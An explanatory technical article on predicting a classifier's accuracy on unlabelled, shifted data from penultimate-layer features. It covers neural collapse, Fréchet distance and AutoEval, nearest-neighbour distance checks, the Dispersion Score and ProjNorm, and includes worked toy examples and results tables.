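# Predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data from its penultimate-layer features

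## The problem and the parts of a classifier that the methods read

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For a photograph the output might be "cat"; for a tissue slide, "tumour" or "no tumour". The classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs for which the output is right. Developers measure it on a test set, a collection of inputs that the model did not meet in training and for which people have already recorded the right class, or label. With M inputs, labels y_i and predictions ŷ_i,

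accuracy = (number of inputs with ŷ_i = y_i) / M.

The labels stand inside the formula, so nobody can compute it on data that lack them.

Most data that a model is used on have no labels. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, called the task of estimating accuracy without labels "automatic model evaluation". In licence-plate recognition, one of their examples, labelling plates is expensive, and even labelling every car would not cover the light and weather conditions in which the cameras have to work.

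Accuracy on the old test set is a poor substitute for accuracy measured on the new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the originals. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain this, since 10,000 labelled images (the size of the new ImageNet set) are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one point. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Since accuracy fell this much on a careful copy of the test set, there is little reason to expect the old score to hold in a new hospital.

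Source data are the labelled data on which developers trained and validated the classifier. Target data are the unlabelled data on which someone wants to know the classifier's accuracy, and a distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. An accuracy estimate may draw on the trained model with all its internal values, the target inputs, and sometimes the source data. The method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) requires the model, source data held back from training, and unlabelled target data. Source data can be private or lost, so a method that doesn't need them has a practical advantage.

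Accuracy estimation is easy to confuse with domain adaptation and out-of-distribution detection. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas domain adaptation changes the model to do better on the target data. It also usually deals with known classes only, whereas out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that belong to none of them. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) separates such inputs from noisy or corrupted examples of known classes.

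### From input to prediction

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a deep classifier in the standard way, as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder, or feature extractor, is every layer except the last. It turns the input x, such as a grid of pixel values, into a vector z, whose coordinates are the penultimate-layer features. In ResNet-18, a common image network, z has 512 coordinates. Training shapes them so that the linear head can tell the classes apart, but nobody assigns a meaning to each coordinate.

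That final step uses one weight vector w_k and one number b_k, the bias, for each of the K classes. It produces a logit for every class:

ℓ_k = w_k · z + b_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k + b_k,

where θ_k is the angle between the features and the weight of class k. The second form matters for everything that reads the last layers. A logit can be large because the feature vector is long, or because it points closely along the class weight, and the logit alone does not tell the two apart.

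The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)).

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and therefore the largest p_k. The largest p_k is the model's confidence. When a method uses the predicted class in place of the unknown label, that class is called a pseudo-label.

Each step discards some information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits (4, −2, −2) and (10, 4, 4) give identical softmax outputs. The prediction keeps only the top-ranked class, not its margin over the others. This is one reason to look at stages before the final probabilities.

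### Three kinds of shift

A labelled dataset has a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. It factors as P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how labels depend on inputs. It also factors as P(y) P(x | y), where P(y) is how common each class is and P(x | y) is what members of that class look like. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes. The everyday examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

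In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. An example is a model trained to classify photographs of cats and dogs, then applied to cartoons of them. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

In label shift, the class proportions P(y) change but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. This shift can change a classifier's accuracy considerably. Suppose a model is right on 95% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones. If 10% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If 40% are sick, its accuracy is 85%, even though its accuracy on each group is the same as before.

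The third type, concept shift, is a change in P(y | x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so the correct label depends on the region. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how well methods recover class proportions after a shift, calls concept shift the hardest type for any model that learns from data. Accuracy can fall sharply even when the inputs look the same as before.

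Real shifts mix these types, and unlabelled inputs do not reveal the mixture. Garg and colleagues prove that target accuracy cannot be determined without some assumption about the shift. People usually assume that P(y | x) does not change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to performance estimation methods, and adds that the field has mostly worked under strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

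### Test beds

To check an estimate, researchers need labelled target data, with the labels hidden from the method until the comparison. The easiest way to get such data is to corrupt labelled images artificially. ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, giving 75 versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Each benchmark also has four extra corruption types, which is why some studies count 95 versions.

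Natural shifts arise without anyone deliberately corrupting the data. One example is ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues. WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), contains ten datasets whose shifts come from the application, such as tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data or wildlife photographs from new camera traps. On one WILDS dataset, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

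Koh and colleagues study robustness rather than accuracy estimation, but they note that robustness to synthetic shifts need not carry over to real ones. This is a reason to distrust an estimator tested only on blur and noise. They also left several real datasets out of their benchmark because the shifts caused no appreciable loss of performance, which shows that data can shift substantially without accuracy falling much.

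### Two tasks and three yardsticks

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. The dataset-centric task is to estimate how accurate one fixed model is on each of many unlabelled datasets. The model-centric task is to determine which of many candidate models does best on one unlabelled dataset.

Success at one does not imply success at the other. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues found the order of the models almost unchanged. The old scores were therefore a good guide for choosing between models, but they overestimated accuracy on the new set by more than ten points. The opposite can also happen. Doubling all of a network's features and halving its class weights leaves every logit and prediction unchanged but doubles all distances between features. A raw distance can therefore be informative across datasets for one model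 but meaningless across models.

A distance of this kind is a score, a number expected to rise or fall with accuracy. An estimate is a predicted accuracy in per cent. They call for different yardsticks. For estimates â_1, …, â_n and true accuracies a_1, …, a_n, the mean absolute error is

MAE = (|â_1 − a_1| + … + |â_n − a_n|) / n,

in percentage points. It is the yardstick closest to what a user cares about, and it remains in use well beyond images: *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies it to estimated error rates of radar detectors.

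A score has no such unit, so researchers ask how well a straight line through the points (score, accuracy) fits. The coefficient of determination is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between a_j and the line) / (sum of squared gaps between a_j and the mean accuracy).

It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 when the line does no better than the mean. Spearman's rank correlation ρ drops the straight line and compares only orderings. If d_j is the difference between the rank of item j by score and its rank by accuracy, then, without ties,

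ρ = 1 − 6 (d_1² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1)).

It runs from −1, when the order is reversed, to 1, when the order is the same. For a score that should fall as accuracy rises, such as a distance, a value near −1 is good.

MAE can rank methods differently from ρ and R². If a model's true accuracies on four datasets are 90, 80, 70 and 60%, a method that estimates 80, 70, 60 and 50% has a ρ and R² of exactly 1 but an MAE of 10 points. Another method that estimates 78, 82, 68 and 62% swaps the top two datasets, which lowers ρ to 0.8 and R² to 0.77, but its MAE is only 4.5 points. The first method needs a correction learned from labelled data, and reporting only correlations hides that need. Both correlations also tend to be higher when accuracy varies widely across the datasets. Datasets with noise ranging from faint to severe are far easier to rank than data from five hospitals on which the model's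 accuracies lie within three points of one another.

### Neural collapse

A regularity in late training partly explains why the last layers hold any trace of accuracy. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after the training error had reached zero. They used three network designs and seven image datasets with equally common classes. In all of them, the features and class weights moved towards the same rigid arrangement.

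Let μ_k be the mean feature vector of the training examples of class k, and μ_G the mean over all training examples. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies as training goes on:

1. Features of a class gather at one point. The within-class covariance, Σ_W = average of (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples and classes, goes to 0.
2. The class means spread out evenly. The lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred means μ_k − μ_G and μ_j − μ_G goes to −1/(K − 1).
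3. Class weights line up with class means. If W has the weights w_k as rows and M has the centred means as columns, then Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ goes to 0, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
4. The prediction becomes the nearest class mean. The class with the largest w_k · z + b_k becomes the class with the smallest ‖z − μ_k‖.

The cosine in the second item follows from symmetry. The centred means of equally common classes add up to zero. If they all have the same length, scaled to one, and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1). The corresponding angle is the widest by which K vectors can all be separated from one another. It is 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

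In a collapsed network, the features of a training example lie at the mean of its class and point in the same direction as that class's weight vector. A target input whose features deviate from this pattern shows a possible sign of misclassification.

In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) scaled features and class weights to length one and measured the distance between them, which equals √(2 − 2 cos θ) and so depends only on the angle θ. On ImageNet-C images with heavy Gaussian noise or snow, the features of misclassified images lay far from the weight of the true class and fairly close to the weight of a wrong one. The gap between the two distances widened as the corruption grew worse. Measuring the distance to the true class requires the label, so label-free methods that read alignment have to rely on the distance to the predicted class, where the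 contrast is much weaker. The features of misclassified images were somewhat further from their predicted class weight than those of correctly classified images were from theirs.

The four properties describe training data, and ordinary test data does not fully share them, even without shift. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several networks on five image datasets to zero training error and tracked the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means. This ratio usually fell close to zero on the training set, but never on test data from the same source. The sensible baseline for a target dataset is therefore held-out source data rather than the ideal pattern. Hui and colleagues also point out that a network trained for less than one pass over its data will not collapse, yet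 can match the accuracy of one that does. Partial collapse is still widespread, and *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the geometry appears across many architectures and tasks well before training has fully converged.

### A toy classifier

A small example with three classes and two-dimensional features makes the formulas easy to check by hand. The class weights are unit vectors at 90, 210 and 330 degrees, and there is no bias. Each class has ten test points, all at distance 4 from the origin in the direction of their class's weight vector.

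| Class | Class weight w_k | Features z of its ten points | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (90°) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (4, −2, −2) |
| 2 (210°) | (−0.866, −0.5) | (−3.464, −2) | (−2, 4, −2) |
| 3 (330°) | (0.866, −0.5) | (3.464, −2) | (−2, −2, 4) |

Each point's logit is 4 × cos 0° = 4 for its own class and 4 × cos 120° = −2 for each of the others. The confidence is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e⁻²) = 54.60 / 54.87 = 0.995 for every point, and all thirty predictions are right. The four properties of neural collapse hold exactly. There is no spread within a class, the class means are 120 degrees apart (cosine −1/2), each mean is four times its class weight, and the predicted class is always the one with the nearest mean.

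The length and direction of the feature vector have separate effects in this example. If a point of class 1 moves in to distance 1 while still pointing along its class weight, its logits become (1, −0.5, −0.5). The prediction stays the same, but the confidence drops to 0.69. If it turns while staying at distance 4, the prediction doesn't change until the point has turned 60 degrees, where two classes tie at a logit of 2 and the confidence is just under 0.5. When the point reaches a direction of 210 degrees, the confidence is 0.995 again, but for the wrong class.

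## Measuring how far the features have moved from the training data

The toy classifier works well until its features move. This suggests estimating accuracy on unlabelled data by running the source and target data through the network, measuring the distance between the two sets of features, and expecting lower accuracy at larger distances. Research on domain adaptation had already found that models tend to do better on target data when the two sets of features are close together. Deng and Zheng used this observation to estimate accuracy as a percentage, with a method they call AutoEval.

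### The distance between two clouds of features

Each dataset forms a cloud of points in feature space, one point per input. AutoEval summarises a cloud by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and which coordinates rise and fall together. With S for source and T for target, the Fréchet distance between the clouds is

FD = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½),

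where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the power ½ is a matrix square root.

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. The second measures how much the clouds differ in size and shape, and is zero when their covariances are equal. If both clouds spread along the same axes, with standard deviations s_i and t_i along axis i, the second term simplifies to the sum of (s_i − t_i)² over all axes.

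The thirty points of the toy classifier have their mean at the origin and a variance of 8 in every direction. If every target point moves up by 3, the variance stays the same and the distance is 3² = 9. If every point instead moves halfway towards the origin, the mean stays at the origin, the variance falls to 2, and the distance is 2 × (√8 − √2)² = 4.

*Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (2021) uses the same distance to construct training and test sets that lie far apart, and states that the distance assumes the features follow a Gaussian distribution, a single bell-shaped cloud. Neural collapse instead produces one tight cluster for each class. The distance can still be computed, but it describes only the overall outline of the clusters, not which cluster lies where.

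Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the usual alternative. It averages each function in a chosen family on feature space over both clouds, then takes the largest gap between the two averages. A richer family of functions detects finer differences between the clouds. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the simplest version, the distance between the means, ‖μ_S − μ_T‖. This distance is zero for the toy points that moved halfway to the origin.

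### Fitting distance to accuracy on a meta-set

A Fréchet distance of 9 does not say what the accuracy is. AutoEval learns the conversion from labelled data in five steps:

1. Take a seed set of labelled source images that the classifier did not train on.
2. Transform the whole set in many different ways. Every transformed copy keeps the labels of the originals, and the copies together form the meta-set.
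3. Run the classifier on each copy and record two numbers, the copy's distance from the training data and the classifier's accuracy on it.
4. Fit a straight line through these points, accuracy = w_1 × FD + w_0.
5. Compute the distance of the unlabelled target data and read the accuracy off the line.

Deng and Zheng tried this on a small network trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and on a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs from the COCO collection into 12 classes. To make each copy of the seed set, they cut out the objects, pasted them onto patches of random photographs, and then applied three of six transformations, such as rotation and changes of brightness. This gave 3,000 sets of digits and 1,600 sets of photographs. Within each meta-set, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91.

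They also trained a small neural network to replace the straight line. It takes the Fréchet distance, the mean vector and a compressed form of the covariance as input, so it can use the direction in which the features moved as well as how far. The table compares the line and the network with a baseline that needs no meta-set and predicts accuracy as the share of target images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7. All figures are percentages.

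| Target data | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Share with confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The MAE over the five datasets is 7.3 points for the line and 2.1 for the neural network. Five datasets is a small sample, and the simple baseline did best on the three sets of photographs. But its success depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it underestimates accuracy on those three sets by 6 to 8 points, and choosing the right threshold requires target labels.

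The neural network needs more data than the line, which has only two parameters and already worked well with 50 sets. But the network predicts accuracy better on sets like Caltech, where the line's prediction is almost 14 points too low. Caltech pictures show one prominent object against a plain background, so they are easy to classify even though their features are far from those of COCO's cluttered scenes. Deng and Zheng suggest that the neural network could learn this exception because the meta-set already contained some sets with plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

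### When the real shift is unlike the meta-set

The fitted relation holds for the kinds of change in the meta-set. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the image transformations approximate real variation. If the target data contain entirely different classes, or only images chosen to mislead the classifier, the method still returns an accuracy estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

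To measure how much this matters, Guillory and colleagues fitted a line for each of 12 ImageNet networks on one group of artificial corruptions (noise, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression). They then estimated accuracy on three other groups. The first contained other kinds of corruption, mostly blur. The second contained natural shifts, including the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, video frames and sketches. The third was ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers collected specifically to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

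| Method | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| How easily a second classifier tells source from target features | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Average confidence, with no fitting | 7.5 | about 9 | 47.6 |
| Assuming that accuracy has not changed | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |

On unfamiliar corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicts accuracy with half the error of average confidence. On natural shifts it does worse than average confidence, which needs no meta-set. Distance in general can be a poor guide to accuracy, as the third row shows. A second classifier can often separate sketches from photographs almost perfectly, but how easily it does so is only weakly related to how many sketches the first classifier gets wrong.

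Adding natural shifts to the meta-set is only a partial remedy. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the Fréchet line on natural shifts instead, its error on ImageNet-A was still 69.1 points. A user can check whether the target distance falls within the range that the meta-set covers, and a distance outside that range is a reason to distrust the estimate. A distance within the range is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because a different kind of change can produce the same distance.

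Even a better score than distance has this problem if it must be converted into an error rate, because the conversion requires labelled sets that resemble the real shift. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Dispersion Score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie. This score also needs a regression to turn it into an error rate.

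### Equal distances, different accuracies

Xie and colleagues also found that distance can fail to predict accuracy even when the meta-set and target match. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and compared its accuracy on the corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C. Two of these had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. Two others had MMD distances of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

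No regression can fix this, because a smooth curve that takes only the Fréchet distance as input gives nearly the same estimate for both sets. The estimate must therefore be wrong by about 7 points or more on at least one of them. For the MMD pair, the error on at least one set must be over 9 points.

Features can move away from the training data without changing any prediction, because the linear head's predictions depend on only some directions in feature space. When a feature vector moves by δ, the gap between the logits of classes j and k changes by (w_j − w_k) · δ, where w_j is the head's weight vector for class j. Movement at right angles to all the differences w_j − w_k changes no prediction, but it still adds to the distance. With ten classes, these differences span at most nine dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512-dimensional features, so they can move in at least 503 dimensions without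 changing any prediction. Movement in the remaining dimensions changes a prediction only if the point crosses a decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the largest logit.

The toy classifier has only two feature dimensions, but that is enough to show the problem:

| Change to all thirty points | Distance between means | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up by 3 | 3 | 9 | 100% |
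| Move halfway to the origin | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Move down by 6 | 6 | 36 | 67% |
| Move up by 6 | 6 | 36 | 33% |
| Turn by 120 degrees about the origin | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Moving the features down by 6 pushes only class 1 across a boundary. Moving them up by 6 pushes classes 2 and 3 into the region of class 1, so the same distance causes twice as many errors. The rotation is the extreme case because it moves each class exactly to where another class was, making every prediction wrong while the cloud of features as a whole looks unchanged.

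Real corruptions rarely resemble that turn, and distance remains informative on average. In the same experiments by Xie and colleagues, the Fréchet distance had a rank correlation of 0.964 with accuracy for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, although R² was only 0.858. Accuracy tracked distance least closely when the network made many errors, which is when a user most needs a warning.

One possible response is to describe the cloud in finer detail. In *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2023) note that the Fréchet distance and MMD capture only the global structure of a dataset. They divide the source features into clusters, count what share of the target features lies nearest to each cluster centre, and compare this histogram with that of the source data. In their experiments, this distance tracked the difficulty of test sets better than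 the other two. It would still be zero for the 120-degree turn, because each cluster centre would still have ten points nearest to it. Like the Fréchet distance, the histogram contains no information about whether a point belongs to the class on whose side it lies.

### Checking the distance of each input

Distance can also help flag individual inputs for which the network's confidence is unreliable. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) note in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that accuracy estimates based on confidence are often too high under natural shifts. A network can be very confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data, so they count such inputs as errors regardless of confidence.

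For a target input with features z, let n_1, …, n_25 be the 25 nearest feature vectors from the training data. The average distance is

d(z) = (‖z − n_1‖ + … + ‖z − n_25‖) / 25.

The cut-off is the 99th percentile of this distance on held-out source data, so the check rejects about 1% of source inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker combine this check with Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. The estimated accuracy is the share of target inputs that pass both tests. A refined version uses a separate distance cut-off for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. Both versions set their thresholds from source data alone, so neither needs a meta-set.

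Over 13 classification tasks, the refined version reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%. For digit classifiers trained on MNIST and applied to house numbers, the MAE fell from 49.5 points to 17.4 with a single cut-off and 16.0 with one per class. For ImageNet models applied to sketches, it fell from 6.1 points to 4.8 and 3.3 respectively. On CIFAR-10-C, ATC was off by only 1.2 points, which left little room for improvement.

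The check increased the error on one task, classifying animals in WILDS camera-trap pictures, from 7.2 points to 7.9 with a single cut-off and to 9.1 with one cut-off per class. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to the held-out source data, which lacked some of the 182 classes and so gave poor cut-offs.

The check is also limited by design because it can only lower an estimate. This helps when the original estimate is too high, but inputs far from the training data are not necessarily misclassified, as the Caltech example showed for whole datasets. For models trained on photographs and applied to paintings, cartoons and sketches, the check reduced the estimation error from 46.0 to 26.3 points. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that it may reject too much under shifts this large. They prefer an estimate that is too low to one that is too high, because a low estimate prompts an audit. That preference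 is sensible in a hospital, though frequent false alarms are also a problem.

The check also assumes that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training features, which some training methods deliberately prevent. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined 13 skin-lesion networks trained to make the features of two image collections look alike, although only one collection had labels. Images from the unlabelled collection tended to land closer to the training data than familiar test images did. Measured by distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, a randomly chosen unlabelled image ranked as more distant than a randomly chosen familiar one only 41% of the time. The features still differed between the collections, and classifiers trained on them to tell the collections apart ranked such pairs correctly 72 to 81% of the time. Tran measured the detection of unlabelled images and did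 not estimate accuracy, but a distance check in such a network would miss most of these images, and the estimate would then depend on confidence alone.

### Carrying the fitted relation over to new models

Raw distances are not comparable across networks, so anyone using AutoEval has to repeat the fit for each new model. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaEvaluator, a system designed to share most of that work between models. It handles both image classifiers and models that translate questions into database queries.

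MetaEvaluator describes a shift by the Fréchet distance and two other distances. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far inputs lie from the source mean relative to the spread in each direction, which makes rare cases stand out. A sliced Wasserstein distance compares the two sets of features after projecting them onto lines. A small neural network estimates accuracy from these three distances and a context vector, a list of 512 numbers specific to each model that encodes how that model's accuracy responds to shifts.

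Training uses a pool of reference models and many labelled datasets. It alternates between adjusting each model's context vector to reduce the error of the estimates, with the shared network fixed, and adjusting the shared network with the context vectors fixed. A new model needs only a new context vector, which can be fitted in a few steps. Assessing a new model takes one to two minutes in total, compared with about three hours for methods that require retraining each time.

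On five image classifiers outside the reference pool, the MAE was 3.8 points, against 11.8 for AutoEval. Much of this gain comes from the shared network. When Pham and colleagues instead averaged the new model's accuracy on the labelled datasets with the most similar distances, the error was about 10 points. Fitting the context vector for each new model requires that model's true accuracy on labelled datasets, so only the final target data can be unlabelled.

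The method still depends on a suitable meta-set, and it also depends on suitable reference models. Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million images with controlled changes of lighting, material, camera, background and context, and drew 30,000 datasets from this collection and its counterpart for database queries. With good coverage, the error was 3.1 points. It rose to 6.8 when they cut the coverage of shifts to a quarter or less, and to 7.5 when the reference pool included fewer than a quarter of the architectures under test.

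## Measuring how well the features separate into clusters

Every distance in the previous section compares target features with source features. Xie and colleagues proposed the Dispersion Score, which measures how far apart the clusters of target features are and needs only the target data and the trained model. They had plotted the features of CIFAR-10 test images while lowering the contrast step by step. Training images form ten well-separated clusters in feature space, but as the contrast fell, the clusters of test images moved closer together and accuracy dropped.

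### The Dispersion Score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the target inputs through the network and record the feature vector and predicted class of each.
2. Group the feature vectors by predicted class. Cluster j then contains m_j vectors.
3. Compute the centroid μ_j of each cluster, which is the mean of its vectors, and the mean μ of all target features.
4. Square the distance from each centroid to μ, multiply it by the cluster size m_j, and add up the results.
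5. Divide the sum by K − 1, where K is the number of classes, and take the natural logarithm.

In one line,

S = log[(m_1‖μ_1 − μ‖² + … + m_K‖μ_K − μ‖²) / (K − 1)].

The expression inside the logarithm is the between-group mean square from analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have different means. The logarithm doesn't change the ranking of datasets. The classifier should be more accurate on datasets with higher scores.

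In the toy classifier, the overall mean is the origin and each of the three centroids lies at distance 4 from it. The sum is 3 × 10 × 4² = 480 and half of that is 240, so the score is log 240 = 5.48. The next table applies the score to the changes from the previous section. Moving the points down by 6 leaves the ten points of class 1 tied between the other two classes, and the score is calculated with those points split evenly.

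| Change to all thirty points | Accuracy | Fréchet distance | Dispersion Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 5.48 |
| Move up by 3 | 100% | 9 | 5.48 |
| Move halfway to the origin | 100% | 4 | 4.09 |
| Move down by 6 | 67% | 36 | 4.38 |
| Move up by 6 | 33% | 36 | −∞ |
| Turn by 120 degrees about the origin | 0% | 0 | 5.48 |

The Dispersion Score handles some of these cases better than the Fréchet distance. Moving all the points up by 3 changes neither the predictions nor the score. Moving them up by 6 puts all thirty into one cluster, whose centroid is the overall mean, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The Fréchet distance is 36 whether the points move up or down by 6, but the Dispersion Score is correctly lower for the upward move, which reduces accuracy more.

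The score does not track accuracy in two other rows. Moving every point halfway to the origin lowers the score to log 60 = 4.09, below that of the set with ten errors, although every prediction is still right. Rotating the points by 120 degrees makes every prediction wrong, but the score stays at 5.48 because the clusters are as far apart as before.

Multiplying all features by c adds 2 log c to the score, so doubling them adds 1.39. Raw scores, like raw distances, are therefore not comparable across networks. Scaling every feature vector to length one removes this dependence on length. The toy score is then log 15 = 2.71 both before and after the halving. But normalisation also discards any information about accuracy that the lengths contain.

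The score also grows with the size of the dataset, because the formula sums over all inputs without dividing by their number. Three hundred toy points in the same positions would score log 2,400 = 7.78. Comparing datasets therefore requires using samples of equal size or dividing the sum by the number of inputs. This did not affect the main experiments by Xie and colleagues, where every test set had 10,000 images.

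### The bound on Bayes error

Xie and colleagues motivate the score with a classical result about the best possible classifier. Suppose someone knew exactly how likely each class is at every point in feature space and always chose the likeliest. The error rate of this ideal rule is the Bayes error, and no classifier can do better on the same features, as Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014) explain in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*. For two classes with shares P_1 and P_2 and feature densities f_1 and f_2, it equals

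E = ∫ min(P_1 f_1(z), P_2 f_2(z)) dz,

which measures how much the two classes overlap. Calculating it requires the true densities, which nobody has, so statisticians have looked for upper bounds. Xie and colleagues use

E ≤ 2 P_1 P_2 / (1 + P_1 P_2 Δ),

where Δ is a distance between the classes. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which for a single feature is the squared gap between the class means divided by the variance within the classes. With equally common classes the bound becomes 0.5 / (1 + Δ/4). If the means lie two standard deviations apart, Δ is 4 and the bound is 25%. At six standard deviations Δ is 36 and the bound is 5%. For bell-shaped classes of equal spread the actual Bayes errors are 15.9% and 0.13%, so the bound is loose, but it does fall as the classes move apart.

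For more than two classes, a recursive formula leaves out one class at a time and combines the bounds for those that remain. With three equally common classes and a bound of 5% for each pair, the overall bound is 10%. The recursion takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and Xie and colleagues propose the Dispersion Score as a substitute that takes little.

The Dispersion Score differs from Δ in two ways. It uses predicted classes rather than true ones, and it doesn't divide by the spread within the classes. Halving all the features therefore changes the score, as the toy example showed, but leaves Δ unchanged. Halving them also leaves the Bayes error unchanged, because that error depends on how far the class densities differ, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) points out that any one-to-one transformation of the features preserves that difference.

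A larger gap in the argument is that the bound applies to the ideal classifier, not to the one in use. Tumer and Ghosh (2003), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation Using Classifier Ensembles*, treat the Bayes error as a floor against which to judge a given classifier. A deployed network's linear head has fixed weights, so a shift can raise the network's error far above that floor. An upper bound on the Bayes error doesn't limit how far. After the 120-degree turn, for instance, the toy classes remain perfectly separable and the Bayes error is zero, but the classifier gets every example wrong. The bound makes the score plausible, but only experiments can show whether the score tracks the accuracy of real networks.

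### Results on corrupted images

Xie and colleagues trained three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50) on each of three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. They computed the score on corrupted test sets, 95 for each CIFAR collection and 75 for TinyImageNet, and measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between the score and the true error.

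The strongest competitor was Projection Norm, or ProjNorm, which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*. ProjNorm measures a shift by retraining the network:

1. Label the target inputs with the deployed classifier's own predictions.
2. Take the pretrained network from which the classifier started and fine-tune it on these pseudo-labels.
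3. Fine-tune a second copy on the same number of labelled source inputs, and compute the Euclidean distance between the parameters of the two copies.

A larger distance predicts a higher error. Yu and colleagues use a linear model with more coefficients than training examples to explain why this can work. Such a model gives no weight to directions in which the training inputs never vary. If target inputs vary in those directions, the correct answers change while the model's outputs stay the same, so no measure based on the outputs can detect the error. Retraining on the target inputs recovers only the part of the old model that lies in the directions in which those inputs vary. The less these directions overlap with those of the training inputs, the further the new model ends up from the old one.

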